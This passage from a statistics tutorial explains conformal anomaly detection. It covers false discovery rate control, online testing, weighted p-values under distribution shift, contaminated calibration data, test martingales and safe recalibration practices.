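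The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR despite the dependence between p-values, because when one nominal input has a higher p-value, the other p-values are more likely to be high too. This property is called positive regression dependence on a subset, or PRDS. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the procedure keeps the FDR at or below π₀q under PRDS. Bates and colleagues prove that split conformal p-values have this property, provided that the nominal inputs are independent and their scores have no ties.

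For example, suppose three calibration scores and the score of one nominal input are, in some order, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the nominal input has the lowest score, its p-value is 1/4 and the calibration scores are 2, 3 and 4. A second input that scores 2.5 then has a p-value of 2/4. If the nominal input has the highest score, its p-value is 1, the calibration scores are 1, 2 and 3, and the second input's p-value rises to 3/4. In general, the higher the nominal input ranks among the pooled scores, the lower the remaining calibration scores and the higher the p-values of the other inputs.

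This result covers the split procedure. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) notes that full and cross-validated conformal p-values generally lack the PRDS property. An operator who uses the exact neighbour ranks from Step 4 therefore has valid p-values for single inputs but no proof that the procedure controls the FDR over a batch.

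The FDR guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. Step 4 showed how far an operator with an unlucky calibration set can exceed the target. The calibration-conditional p-values described there also remedy this problem for batches.

### How many calibration points a batch needs

With n calibration points, a conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). If a batch of m inputs contains one true anomaly and nothing else stands out, the procedure flags the anomaly only if its p-value is at most q/m. For 100,000 inputs and q = 0.1, this threshold is one in a million, so the operator needs at least 999,999 calibration points to catch even the most extreme anomaly.

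Several anomalies can be flagged together even if each would be missed alone, because the p-value threshold for flagging k inputs, qk/m, rises with k. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the procedure can flag k inputs only if k is at least m/(q(n + 1)). With 9,999 calibration points, it flags either at least 100 of the day's inputs or none.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 anomalies score below every calibration point, and that about 10 nominal inputs do too by chance. These 90 inputs all get the lowest possible p-value, but they are too few for the procedure to flag any of them. Doubling the calibration set to 19,999 points lowers the minimum number of such inputs to 50. The procedure then flags the same 80 anomalies and about 5 nominal inputs, so about 6% of the alerts are false.

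Marandon and colleagues recommend using as many calibration points as test inputs when the operator has enough nominal data. The minimum number of detections is then 1/q, or 10 for q = 0.1. Calibration-conditional p-values need more calibration points. With the Simes adjustment at 90% confidence, the smallest p-value from n calibration points is about 4.6/n, so detecting a single anomaly among 100,000 inputs at the same q requires about 4.6 million calibration points.

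Processing the inputs in hourly batches helps only if the anomalies arrive together, because otherwise it divides the anomalies as well as the inputs. It also weakens the guarantee, because the FDR is controlled within each hour but not over the day's combined alerts.

### Testing groups of inputs

When inputs come in groups, such as sessions or accounts, the operator can test each group instead of each input. Bates and colleagues used Fisher's test to combine the p-values within groups of ten, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with Storey's correction to the group p-values. Because the groups are small, the inflation described above stays slight.

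On the credit card data, this detected 98% of the groups that contained anomalies, at a target FDR of 0.1. Testing inputs one by one found 68% of the anomalies at the looser target of 0.2. On the Digits data, the figures were 97% and 42%. The average FDR met the target on all seven data sets, but the 90th percentile across calibration sets exceeded it on every one.

In the simulation this experiment is modelled on, half of the inputs in each affected group were anomalies. A session with one strange message among nine ordinary ones would be much harder to detect. An alert also covers the whole group, so someone still has to find the anomaly in it.

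### Learning the score from the batch itself

Step 5 showed that nominal data can't tell the operator which direction anomalies will take. A batch of new inputs can, if it contains enough of them. Marandon and colleagues use this in a method called AdaDetect:

1. Split the nominal data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration points with the new inputs, without marking which is which.
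3. Train a classifier to tell the training part from the mixture.
4. Score each point in the mixture by the predicted probability that it belongs to the training part, so that higher scores mean more normal.
5. Compute conformal p-values for the new inputs against the calibration points, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Both classes contain nominal points, but only the mixture contains anomalies, so the classifier can tell the classes apart only by learning what anomalies look like. In the server example from Step 5, it could learn from the batch whether very short or very long gaps are over-represented.

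Using test inputs for training would normally invalidate the p-values. AdaDetect avoids this by meeting the condition from Step 4 that shuffling the points in the mixture must not change the scoring function. Marandon and colleagues prove that the p-values are then valid and PRDS. The FDR is at most π₀q for any classifier, however bad. It equals π₀q when q(n + 1)/m is a whole number, where n is the number of calibration points only.

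Training the classifier directly to separate the calibration points from the new inputs would violate the condition. A flexible classifier could memorise the calibration points and give them high scores, which would make even nominal test inputs look unusual.

The nominal points in the mixture do not change the ideal ranking, which by the Neyman–Pearson lemma is by f₁/f₀. If anomalies make up a fraction γ of the mixture, its density divided by the nominal density is (1 − γ) + γ f₁/f₀, which rises with f₁/f₀. AdaDetect can therefore estimate the ranking without anyone having to guess f₁. The best possible classifier under cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, puts points in the right order, but under the hinge loss of support vector machines it outputs only a yes or no, which leaves most points tied.

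Learning from the batch is harder when anomalies are rare. With 100,000 calibration points and the day's 100,000 inputs, the classifier would have to detect 100 anomalies among 200,000 points. If the anomalies have little in common, a score based on nominal data alone may do better. AdaDetect also has to retrain its classifier for every batch.

### Using the time or place of an input

Anomalies often cluster, for example in the hours when attackers are active. In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun and colleagues use such patterns to decide which inputs get a looser cutoff. One simple way to loosen the cutoff is to divide each p-value by a weight that is larger where anomalies seem more common, then run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This can invalidate the guarantee if the weights are learned from the same batch.

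Their solution pairs every new input with a spare nominal point. Both get a conformal p-value, and the method divides both by the weight for that input's time or place. If the input is nominal, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the lower value. The number of spare points that win their pair with a value below some cutoff therefore estimates how many nominal inputs do the same. The method picks the loosest cutoff t at which

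(1 + spare points that win with a value of at most t) / (new inputs that win with a value of at most t) ≤ q,

and flags the new inputs counted in the denominator.

Sun and colleagues prove that this keeps the FDR at or below q for any sample size. The weights may depend on the batch as long as swapping the two members of a pair doesn't change the weights. The 1 in the numerator again sets a minimum number of flags. With q = 0.05, the method must flag at least 20 inputs or none.

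They tested it on network traffic with 1,000 attacks among about 8,000 to 26,000 harmless records, using the hour of each record to set the weights. Across 200 random samples at q = 0.05, the method detected more attacks than AdaDetect with the same type of classifier, and the gain was largest when attacks were rarest. The attacks in these data fall mostly in a few working hours, so the weights would help less if attacks were spread evenly over the day. The method also needs many nominal records. With 27,000 inputs in the batch, 27,000 of the 30,000 nominal records are used as spare points, which leaves 3,000 for training and calibration.

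Their simulations are also relevant to the stand-in anomalies from Step 5. An earlier method that sets its weights from labelled anomalies did well when those anomalies resembled the ones in the batch. As the two became less similar, it began to do worse than the same detector without weights.

### Bounding the errors in one batch

An FDR of 0.1 is an average over random draws of the calibration set and the day's inputs, so the share of false alerts on a given day can differ from 10%. With 99,999 calibration points and a cutoff at the 9th-lowest score, we expect about 9 false alerts a day alongside the 80 true ones. In about nine of ten draws, the number of false alerts is between 3 and 17, so the false share is between 4% and 18%.

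Song and colleagues bound the share in the batch at hand. Their method relies on the fact that the joint distribution of nominal p-values depends only on n and m, so a computer can simulate it:

1. Draw n + m uniform random numbers, treat n of them as calibration scores, and compute p-values for the other m.
2. Record the share of these p-values at or below each cutoff t.
3. Repeat many times, and find a curve G(t) that lies above the entire recorded curve in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the runs.
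4. In the real batch, bound the number of false alerts at cutoff t by m · G(t), and divide by the number of inputs flagged.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every cutoff at once, so the operator can try several cutoffs and pick one after seeing the results. FDR control loses its guarantee if q is chosen this way. Song and colleagues simulated an analyst who starts at q = 0.05 and raises it in steps of 0.05 until the procedure selects at least 5% of the batch. The final q was lower than the true share of errors, while their bound stayed above that share.

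Two refinements tighten the bound. The first uses the fact that flagging 10 more inputs can add at most 10 false alerts. If a strict cutoff has at most 5 false alerts among 40 flagged inputs, a looser one that flags 50 has at most 15. The second uses the large p-values to limit how many inputs can be nominal, much as Storey's correction does.

In a simulation with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test inputs, a tenth of them anomalies, the 90% bound held at every cutoff in 96 of 100 runs. In a related task, selecting promising pairs of drugs and disease targets, it held in 92 of 100. Song and colleagues acknowledge that covering every cutoff can make the bound loose at any particular one.

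The version that Song and colleagues favour shapes the curve only between t = 0.01 and t = 0.99 and holds it constant below that range. For 100,000 inputs, it would allow for at least 1,000 false alerts even at a cutoff of 0.0001, which is too high a limit to be useful for a queue of 89. An operator with rare anomalies therefore also needs to set the lower end of the range near the cutoffs they expect to use.

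### Inputs that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs the whole batch before it can flag any input, but a detector that screens prompts before they reach a model has to decide on each one as it arrives. Rerunning the procedure after each arrival would not solve this, because later inputs could reverse decisions that the operator has already acted on.

Online methods give each input its own level, based only on earlier decisions. One of the simplest, known as LOND, divides the target q into shares γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to 1 and tests input t at level

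αₜ = q · γₜ · (D + 1),

where D is the number of inputs flagged so far. If input t is a false alarm, at least D + 1 inputs have been flagged, so it adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false discovery proportion. It happens with probability at most αₜ, so its expected contribution is at most qγₜ. Over all inputs, these contributions add up to no more than q. Other methods, such as SAFFRON, make the budget last longer by charging it only for inputs whose p-values exceed a set threshold.

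The minimum p-value is an even bigger obstacle here than in a batch. With 9,999 calibration points, that minimum is 0.0001, so the detector can flag an input only if its level is at least 0.0001. Before the first alert, LOND's levels add up to at most q = 0.1, so no more than 1,000 inputs can have a level that high, however the operator sets the shares. At 100,000 inputs a day, 1,000 inputs arrive in about 14 minutes and include about one anomaly. If the detector misses that anomaly and raises no false alarm, it may never flag anything.

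Reusing one calibration set also undermines the proof for LOND, which requires a nominal p-value to be at most αₜ with probability at most αₜ, whatever happened before. A long run of past alerts suggests that the calibration set makes p-values too low, and the next p-value comes from the same set. *CAP* (2024), which uses SAFFRON with conformal p-values, warns that this may invalidate online FDR control and suggests calibration-conditional p-values instead. Once the calibration set is fixed, these are independent, and with the stated confidence they are valid for all future inputs. Their minimum p-value is higher, which would reduce the 1,000 inputs above to about 217.

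*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) instead updates the calibration set as inputs arrive. The p-values of nominal inputs are then independent, because a new point's rank among all earlier nominal points does not depend on how those points ranked when they arrived. As the set grows, the smallest possible p-value also falls. For anomaly detection, however, someone has to determine which past inputs were nominal, including those the detector passed, and this is hard to do without bias (Step 4).

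### Which rate to control

A fixed false-alarm level suits a detector that must decide immediately and treat identical inputs alike. It also makes the workload predictable. With 100,000 mostly nominal inputs and time for 500 reviews, a level of 0.004 produces about 400 false alerts and leaves time to review up to 100 true ones. Most alerts will be false, but that can be acceptable. For example, 13 reviews per anomaly is worthwhile if each review takes a minute and a missed anomaly causes days of repair work.

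FDR control suits batches in which every alert triggers a significant action, such as suspending an account or calling a customer. It needs a large calibration set and enough anomalies to meet the minimum. A batch with no flags may still contain anomalies, so reviewers with time to spare should still check the inputs with the lowest p-values. The bound of Song and colleagues works better when a decision rests on one particular batch, or when the analyst wants to choose the cutoff after seeing the results.

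When even one false alert would do serious harm, the operator can limit the probability of any false alert in the batch. The simplest way is to flag only inputs with p-values of at most α/m. This cutoff is as strict as the one a lone anomaly must meet under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but it does not loosen when there are more anomalies.

That looser cutoff can be a drawback of FDR control. Suppose a broken program sends 9,000 obviously malformed inputs in a day. With q = 0.1, the procedure could flag 1,000 ordinary inputs and still meet its target, because 90% of its alerts would be correct. The operator can prevent this by filtering out known faults with a fixed rule before computing p-values, and applying the same rule to the calibration set.

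## Step 7: Keep the rate valid when normal data changes

The guarantees in Steps 4 and 6 assume that new nominal inputs are exchangeable with the calibration points. This assumption can hold when a detector goes into service and fail later, for example because the service gains users in another country or an engineer changes the input preprocessing. The detector will still produce p-values between 0 and 1, but a p-value of 0.01 may no longer correspond to 1% of nominal inputs, and the value alone doesn't show whether it does.

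### When the mix of normal inputs changes

Suppose a service receives short questions and long documents. In the calibration data, five sixths of the inputs are questions and one sixth are documents. Documents vary more, so they tend to score lower. At the operator's cutoff, the detector flags 0.2% of nominal questions and 5% of nominal documents, or 1% of nominal inputs overall.

A year later, half of the inputs are documents. The questions and documents themselves haven't changed, but the overall false-alarm rate is now the average of 0.2% and 5%, or 2.6%. With 100,000 inputs a day, false alerts rise from 1,000 to 2,600 a day. If questions had become more common instead, the rate would have fallen.

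*The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) notes that, for any such change, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the example, it is 1/3, so the bound is 34%, which is correct but far too loose to be useful.

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, weighting the calibration points can correct for it. The weight w(x) is the density of nominal inputs in service at x, divided by their density in the calibration data. Here a question has weight (1/2)/(5/6) = 0.6 and a document has weight (1/2)/(1/6) = 3. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, replace the counts in the conformal p-value with sums of weights:

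p(η) = ( w(η) + Σ w(xᵢ) over calibration points with s(xᵢ) ≤ s(η) ) / ( w(η) + Σ w(xᵢ) over all calibration points ).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The proof in Step 4 relied on each of the n + 1 points being equally likely to be the new one. After a shift, the probability that a given point is the new one is proportional to its weight, so by the same argument, a nominal input has a p-value of at most α with probability at most α.

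Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 questions with weight 0.6 each and 200 documents with weight 3 each, so the weights add up to 1,200. A new document arrives, and only 2 questions and 9 documents score no higher than it does. Its ordinary p-value is 12/1,201, just under 0.01, so the detector flags it. Its weighted p-value is (3 + 2 × 0.6 + 9 × 3)/1,203, or about 0.026, so the detector doesn't flag it when it uses the weights.

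### What weighting costs

Weighting reduces the amount of information in the calibration set. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, measure this with the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is 667 in the example, down from 1,200. They also point out that the smallest possible p-value now depends on the input's own weight. For a document it is 3/1,203, or 0.0025, so a detector at level 0.001 can never flag one. Drawing a random number, as in Step 4, removes this minimum but makes the decision partly a matter of luck. Even a document that scores below every calibration point would trigger an alert at level 0.001 only 40% of the time.

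The effective sample size can still overstate how precisely the cutoff is estimated. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives how much a detector's false-alarm rate varies from one large calibration set to another. The variation depends most on the weights of the points beyond the cutoff. If nearly all of those points are documents with weight 3, the rate varies about as much as it would with 1,200/3 = 400 unweighted points. At level 0.01, 90% of detectors would then have a rate between roughly 0.3% and 1.9%.

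Pournaderi also shows that the usual 1/√n rate of improvement requires the average squared weight to be finite. This average can become infinite after a change that seems modest, such as when nominal inputs follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation grows by a factor of √2 or more. A few calibration points in the tails then dominate the sums, and error margins based on the normal distribution are wrong.

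### Errors in estimated weights

Operators rarely know the weights exactly. Hennhöfer and Preisach estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from recent ones. The estimated weight is the predicted probability that an input is recent, divided by the probability that it comes from the calibration set, and multiplied by the ratio of the two sample sizes.

Underestimating the weights of low-scoring kinds of input causes too many false alarms, and overestimating them causes too few. Jin and Candès bound the resulting increase in the FDR, and the same reasoning works for the false-alarm rate of a single input. If every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, the rate is at most

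αγ² / (1 + α(γ² − 1)).

For α = 0.01, this is 1.4% with γ = 1.2 and 3.9% with γ = 2. An error that multiplies all the weights by the same number has no effect because it cancels.

Errors in the weights compound when the operator tests several inputs together. Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026), in *CONFHIT*, construct a weighted p-value for a whole batch of computer-generated molecules and note that it can also be used to test for outliers. The calculation multiplies the weights of the inputs in the batch, so if ten weights were each 10% too high, their product would be about 2.6 times the correct value.

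Very large estimated weights are the least reliable. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) warns that weights learned without an upper limit vary greatly from sample to sample, and proposes capping them. Hennhöfer and Preisach cap theirs at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Capping makes the weights more stable but can remove the correction they are meant to provide. If only 3% of the calibration inputs are of a kind that has since become common, a cap at the 95th percentile of the calibration weights gives those inputs the same weight as the rest.

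In anomaly detection, the recent inputs include anomalies, and a classifier that uses every feature will learn to recognise them and give them large weights. In the example, an input with a weight above about 12 has a p-value above 0.01 however low its score, so the detector would stop flagging these anomalies. It is safer to estimate the weights from a few features that describe the change in the mix of inputs, such as language, customer type or length.

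Jin and Candès used this kind of shift in a test on 41,188 records of marketing calls, with successful calls as the anomalies. They changed the mix by age, marital status, education and housing, and the weighted p-values kept the FDR within its target. But they knew the true weights, so the test says little about estimated ones. (Weighted p-values can also lack the PRDS property from Step 6. Jin and Candès provide a replacement for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which differed from it on at most five of about 3,700 calls.)

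Weighting cannot help with normal inputs unlike anything in the calibration set, so Hennhöfer and colleagues require the calibration data to include every kind of normal input that occurs in service. Weighting also assumes that normal inputs still look normal. If they don't, the operator needs new data.

### When the rate differs between groups

Even before the mix changed, the detector in the example raised 25 times as many false alarms on documents as on questions. The guarantee still held, because it covers only the average over all nominal inputs. But if the groups are languages or customers, the detector will hold up some users' inputs far more often than others'.

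The solution is to compute each input's p-value using only calibration points from the same group. The false-alarm rate is then at most α in each group, so it stays at most α overall when the mix of groups changes. A separate cutoff for each group would have prevented the rise to 2.6% without any weights.

The choice of cutoff also affects power, the share of anomalies the detector catches. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution within each group, and anomalies score 3 standard deviations lower than nominal inputs. The shared cutoff catches 55% of anomalous questions and 91% of anomalous documents, while separate cutoffs, each set for a 1% false-alarm rate, catch 75% of both.

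At level 0.01, each group needs at least 99 calibration points of its own, and preferably many more. With 200 documents, the cutoff is the second-lowest score, and 90% of detectors calibrated this way would have a false-alarm rate on documents between about 0.2% and 2.4%. The operator must also choose the groups before looking at the calibration scores. If an input's group is unknown, the operator can take the largest of its group p-values, as in the dog-breed experiment in Step 5, but this misses any anomaly that looks ordinary for even one group.

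Some differences in normal data don't form natural groups. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals, which peak at around 8:00 and 18:00. A count that is normal at 8:00 may be very strange at 3:00. To account for this, a localised p-value gives more weight to calibration points from similar circumstances.

Simply weighting each calibration point by its closeness to the new input does not give a valid p-value, because it treats the new input differently from the others. Wu and colleagues describe a correction that restores the symmetry:

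1. Pool the new input with the n calibration points.
2. For each point in the pool, compute its local rank, which is the share of nearby points that score no higher, with closer points counting more.
3. Take as the p-value (1 + the number of calibration points whose local rank is no higher than the new input's) / (n + 1).

Every point now gets the same treatment, so the proof in Step 4 applies. The guarantee is still an average over all nominal inputs, so the rate may differ from 1% at any given hour. It also still requires exchangeability, so localisation does not replace weighting when the mix changes.

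Localisation needs a lot of calibration data. With 1,200 calibration points spread evenly over a day, only about 50 fall within each hour, which is too few to locate the lowest 1% of scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, with a small calibration set, an earlier localised method can do worse than the ordinary p-value. Their own version includes the current batch of test inputs in the local ranks, using estimated weights to reduce the influence of anomalies in the batch. They prove that its p-values remain valid for any sample size.

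### When the calibration set contains anomalies

Calibration data collected from real traffic may include unnoticed anomalies. Suppose there are 499 calibration points and α = 0.01, so the cutoff is the 5th-lowest score. The table shows the six lowest scores in a clean set and in a set where three anomalies have replaced three ordinary points.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (cutoff) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
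| Clean set | −3.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −2.3 |
| With three anomalies | −6.0 | −5.2 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 |

The anomalies have the three lowest scores, which moves the cutoff from −2.4 to −2.8 and lowers the expected false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.4%. If the scores of new anomalies follow a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 1, power falls from 73% to 58%. If five anomalies scored below every ordinary point, the cutoff would be the score of one of them. That score would be below −3.1, so power would be less than 46%.

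Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that the false-alarm rate falls below α if, on average, more than a fraction α of the hidden anomalies score below the cutoff. At α = 0.01, the detector only has to recognise them better than random. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) shows that if anomalies tend to score as more unusual than normal data, contamination can only raise p-values. According to the same paper, the rate can exceed α if someone plants the contamination deliberately or if the anomalies score as normal.

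With a fixed scoring function, this excess is small. The detector flags a nominal input only if fewer than k calibration scores are at or below its own, where k is at most α(n + 1). With n₀ nominal points and n₁ anomalies in the calibration set, a nominal input meets this condition with probability at most k/(n₀ + 1), so the rate is at most

α · (1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)),

whatever the anomalies score. If 5% of the calibration points are anomalies, a target of 1% can rise to only about 1.05%. The greater danger is therefore the loss of power.

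Deleting the lowest-scoring calibration points removes unusual nominal points along with anomalies. Deleting the three lowest scores from the clean set above would raise the false-alarm rate to 1.4%. Bashari and colleagues instead propose Label-Trim, in which people inspect the lowest-scoring points and remove only those they confirm as anomalies. The theory supporting this method applies only if they inspect at most α(n + 1) points.

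The table gives averages over six image data sets at α = 0.01. Power is relative to that of the same scoring function calibrated on clean data. The blind version removed the correct number of points, and Label-Trim used 50 inspections.

| Anomalies in calibration set | Rate if left in | Power if left in | Rate after blind removal | Rate after Label-Trim | Power after Label-Trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
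| 1% | 0.8% | 86% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 65% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 51% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 91% |

Fifty inspections thus recovered most of the lost power. Labelling 50 random points instead and calibrating on the nominal ones detected no anomalies, because level 0.01 needs at least 99 calibration points. All methods shared one scoring function, so the power figures don't measure any damage from anomalies in the training data. Those anomalies can make similar ones look typical (Step 1), and cleaning the calibration set can't reverse this.

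### When inputs depend on each other

Successive video frames look alike, so 10,000 frames from 100 videos contain much less information than 10,000 frames each from a different video. The same is true of messages from a few heavy users.

Suppose an operator collects 1,000 calibration inputs from 10 users, and each user's 100 inputs have nearly the same score. At level 0.01, the cutoff is the 10th-lowest score, which belongs to the lowest-scoring user. An input from an eleventh user falls below it with probability 1/11, so the false-alarm rate for new users is about 9%. The rate for the original 10 users is about 1%, as requested, so counting alarms on more of their inputs would not reveal the problem.

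Dependence is usually weaker than this. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective sample size as

n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ),

where b is the number of inputs per user or video, and ρ is the correlation between two of them in whether they fall below the cutoff. For the 10,000 frames, b is 100. If ρ is 0.2, the effective size is about 480. From the table in Step 4, 90% of detectors would then have a rate between about 0.4% and 1.8%, compared with 0.84% to 1.17% for independent frames.

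The simplest remedy is to calibrate on one randomly chosen input per user or video. The p-value is then valid for a random input from a new user, provided new users resemble the old ones. Level 0.01 requires at least 99 calibration users, however many inputs each one supplies.

Dependence among the inputs in service makes alerts arrive in bursts, because a user who sends one unusual but harmless input is likely to send more. The average rate stays the same, but reviewers get busier days than the binomial distribution predicts.

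### Checking whether p-values stay uniform

If nothing has changed, the p-values of normal inputs should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. To check this, the operator takes a random sample of recent inputs, including flagged ones, and reviewers remove the anomalies. The operator then counts how many of the remaining p-values fall at or below each of a few fixed values.

A general shift in the data shows up sooner in the number of p-values at or below 0.1 than in the number at or below 0.01, because more of the sample is counted. Among 1,000 nominal inputs, about 100 should have p-values of 0.1 or less, and about 10 should have p-values of 0.01 or less. With 999 calibration points, the standard deviation of the count at 0.1 is 13.4, rather than the 9.5 that the binomial formula gives, because the calibration set also varies by chance. A count between about 74 and 126 is therefore no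 evidence of a change.

| Pattern | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Too many low p-values among confirmed nominal inputs | New mix, new kind of normal input or changed software | Shares of known groups and recent software changes |
| Too few low p-values among confirmed nominal inputs | Anomalies in the calibration set, or more of the easy inputs | The lowest-scoring calibration points |
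| Correct rate overall but not within groups | One cutoff for different kinds of input | P-values by group |
| Low p-values in runs | Repeated users or successive frames | The same count with one input per user |
| Too many very low p-values in unreviewed traffic, with the rest even | More anomalies | The flagged inputs themselves |

### Test martingales

An operator who repeats such a check every day will eventually get a false warning, however strict the test. Conformal test martingales avoid this by limiting the probability of ever raising a false warning. The idea is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, starting with a stake of 1. After each input, the stake is multiplied by a factor that depends on the p-value and averages 1 when p-values are uniform. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the power martingale, which uses the factor

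b · p^(b−1),

with b between 0 and 1. For b = 0.5, this is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three inputs in a row with p-values of 0.01 turn 1 into 125.

The detector raises an alarm when the stake reaches a fixed threshold, such as 100. By Ville's inequality, if the stake starts at 1 and the bets are fair, it ever reaches 100 with probability at most 1/100. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the stream runs.

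This protection makes the basic version slow to detect late changes. When p-values are uniform, the stake typically shrinks to about 10⁻⁸⁴ after 1,000 inputs. If all p-values then fell to between 0 and 0.1, the stake would take around 200 inputs to reach 100, compared with about 5 from a fresh start. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software includes a version that is more sensitive to later changes because it keeps adding new starts. The power martingale also misses p-values that are too high. Multiplying the stake by 0.5 + p instead, which also averages 1 when p-values are uniform, detects those.

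Ville's inequality requires each p-value to be valid given everything that came before. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that p-values from a fixed calibration set may not meet this condition, because the set's errors affect the p-value of every input. Bets that adapt to past p-values could also adapt to these errors and grow even though the data has not changed. For the power martingale, the calibration-conditional p-values from Step 4 solve this problem if the inputs are independent. The total probability of a false warning is then at most 1% plus δ, the probability that the calibration set was misleading.

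In their demonstration, the share of anomalies in a stream of spacecraft data rises from 0 to 100% over the second half. A martingale computed from all inputs responds to such an attack just as it does to a change in normal data. To detect only changes in normal data, the operator must compute the martingale only from inputs that reviewers have confirmed as normal.

### When to recalibrate

Some changes call for recalibration without any statistical test. If an engineer changes the scoring function, the features or the software that prepares inputs, the old calibration scores no longer apply. The operator can rescore the stored calibration inputs with the new system, as long as those inputs still resemble current traffic.

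When monitoring shows that the inputs themselves have changed, a new cutoff restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the power. Suppose a tenth of nominal inputs now belong to a new kind that the scoring function ranks below all the others. A new cutoff set for a 1% false-alarm rate falls among these inputs, and any anomaly that scores above it goes unflagged. The scoring function then needs retraining on the new kind as well.

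The choice of inputs for the new calibration set matters more than the schedule. Using only inputs that the detector did not flag raises the false-alarm rate, as Step 4 explained, and each recalibration done this way raises it further. If nothing else changes, a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate would reach about 10% after ten such recalibrations.

Using all recent inputs creates the opposite problem: the detector can learn to accept an attack. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 unusual inputs a day among 100,000, and the operator sets a new 1% cutoff from that traffic. Almost all the inputs below the cutoff will be the attacker's, so the detector will flag almost no normal inputs and will miss milder versions of the attack. If the attacker then sends more inputs of the same kind, the detector will let most of them through after the next recalibration. A slowly failing sensor can have the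 same effect, because each week's readings become the standard for the next.

Comparing each week with the one before can miss such a change. If scores drift by 0.1 standard deviations a week, a weekly comparison may show nothing, but after 20 weeks they have moved by 2 standard deviations. Several precautions make this harder to overlook:

- Draw the new calibration set at random from all recent inputs, and have reviewers remove anomalies, starting with the lowest scores.
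- Keep the original calibration set and continue to compute p-values against it, so that slow changes add up to a visible one.
- Limit how many calibration inputs can come from one user, account or device. A change that comes from a few sources deserves investigation before it becomes part of the new normal.
- Before using a new cutoff, test it on stored anomalies from past incidents. If it catches fewer of them than the old cutoff did, find out why first.
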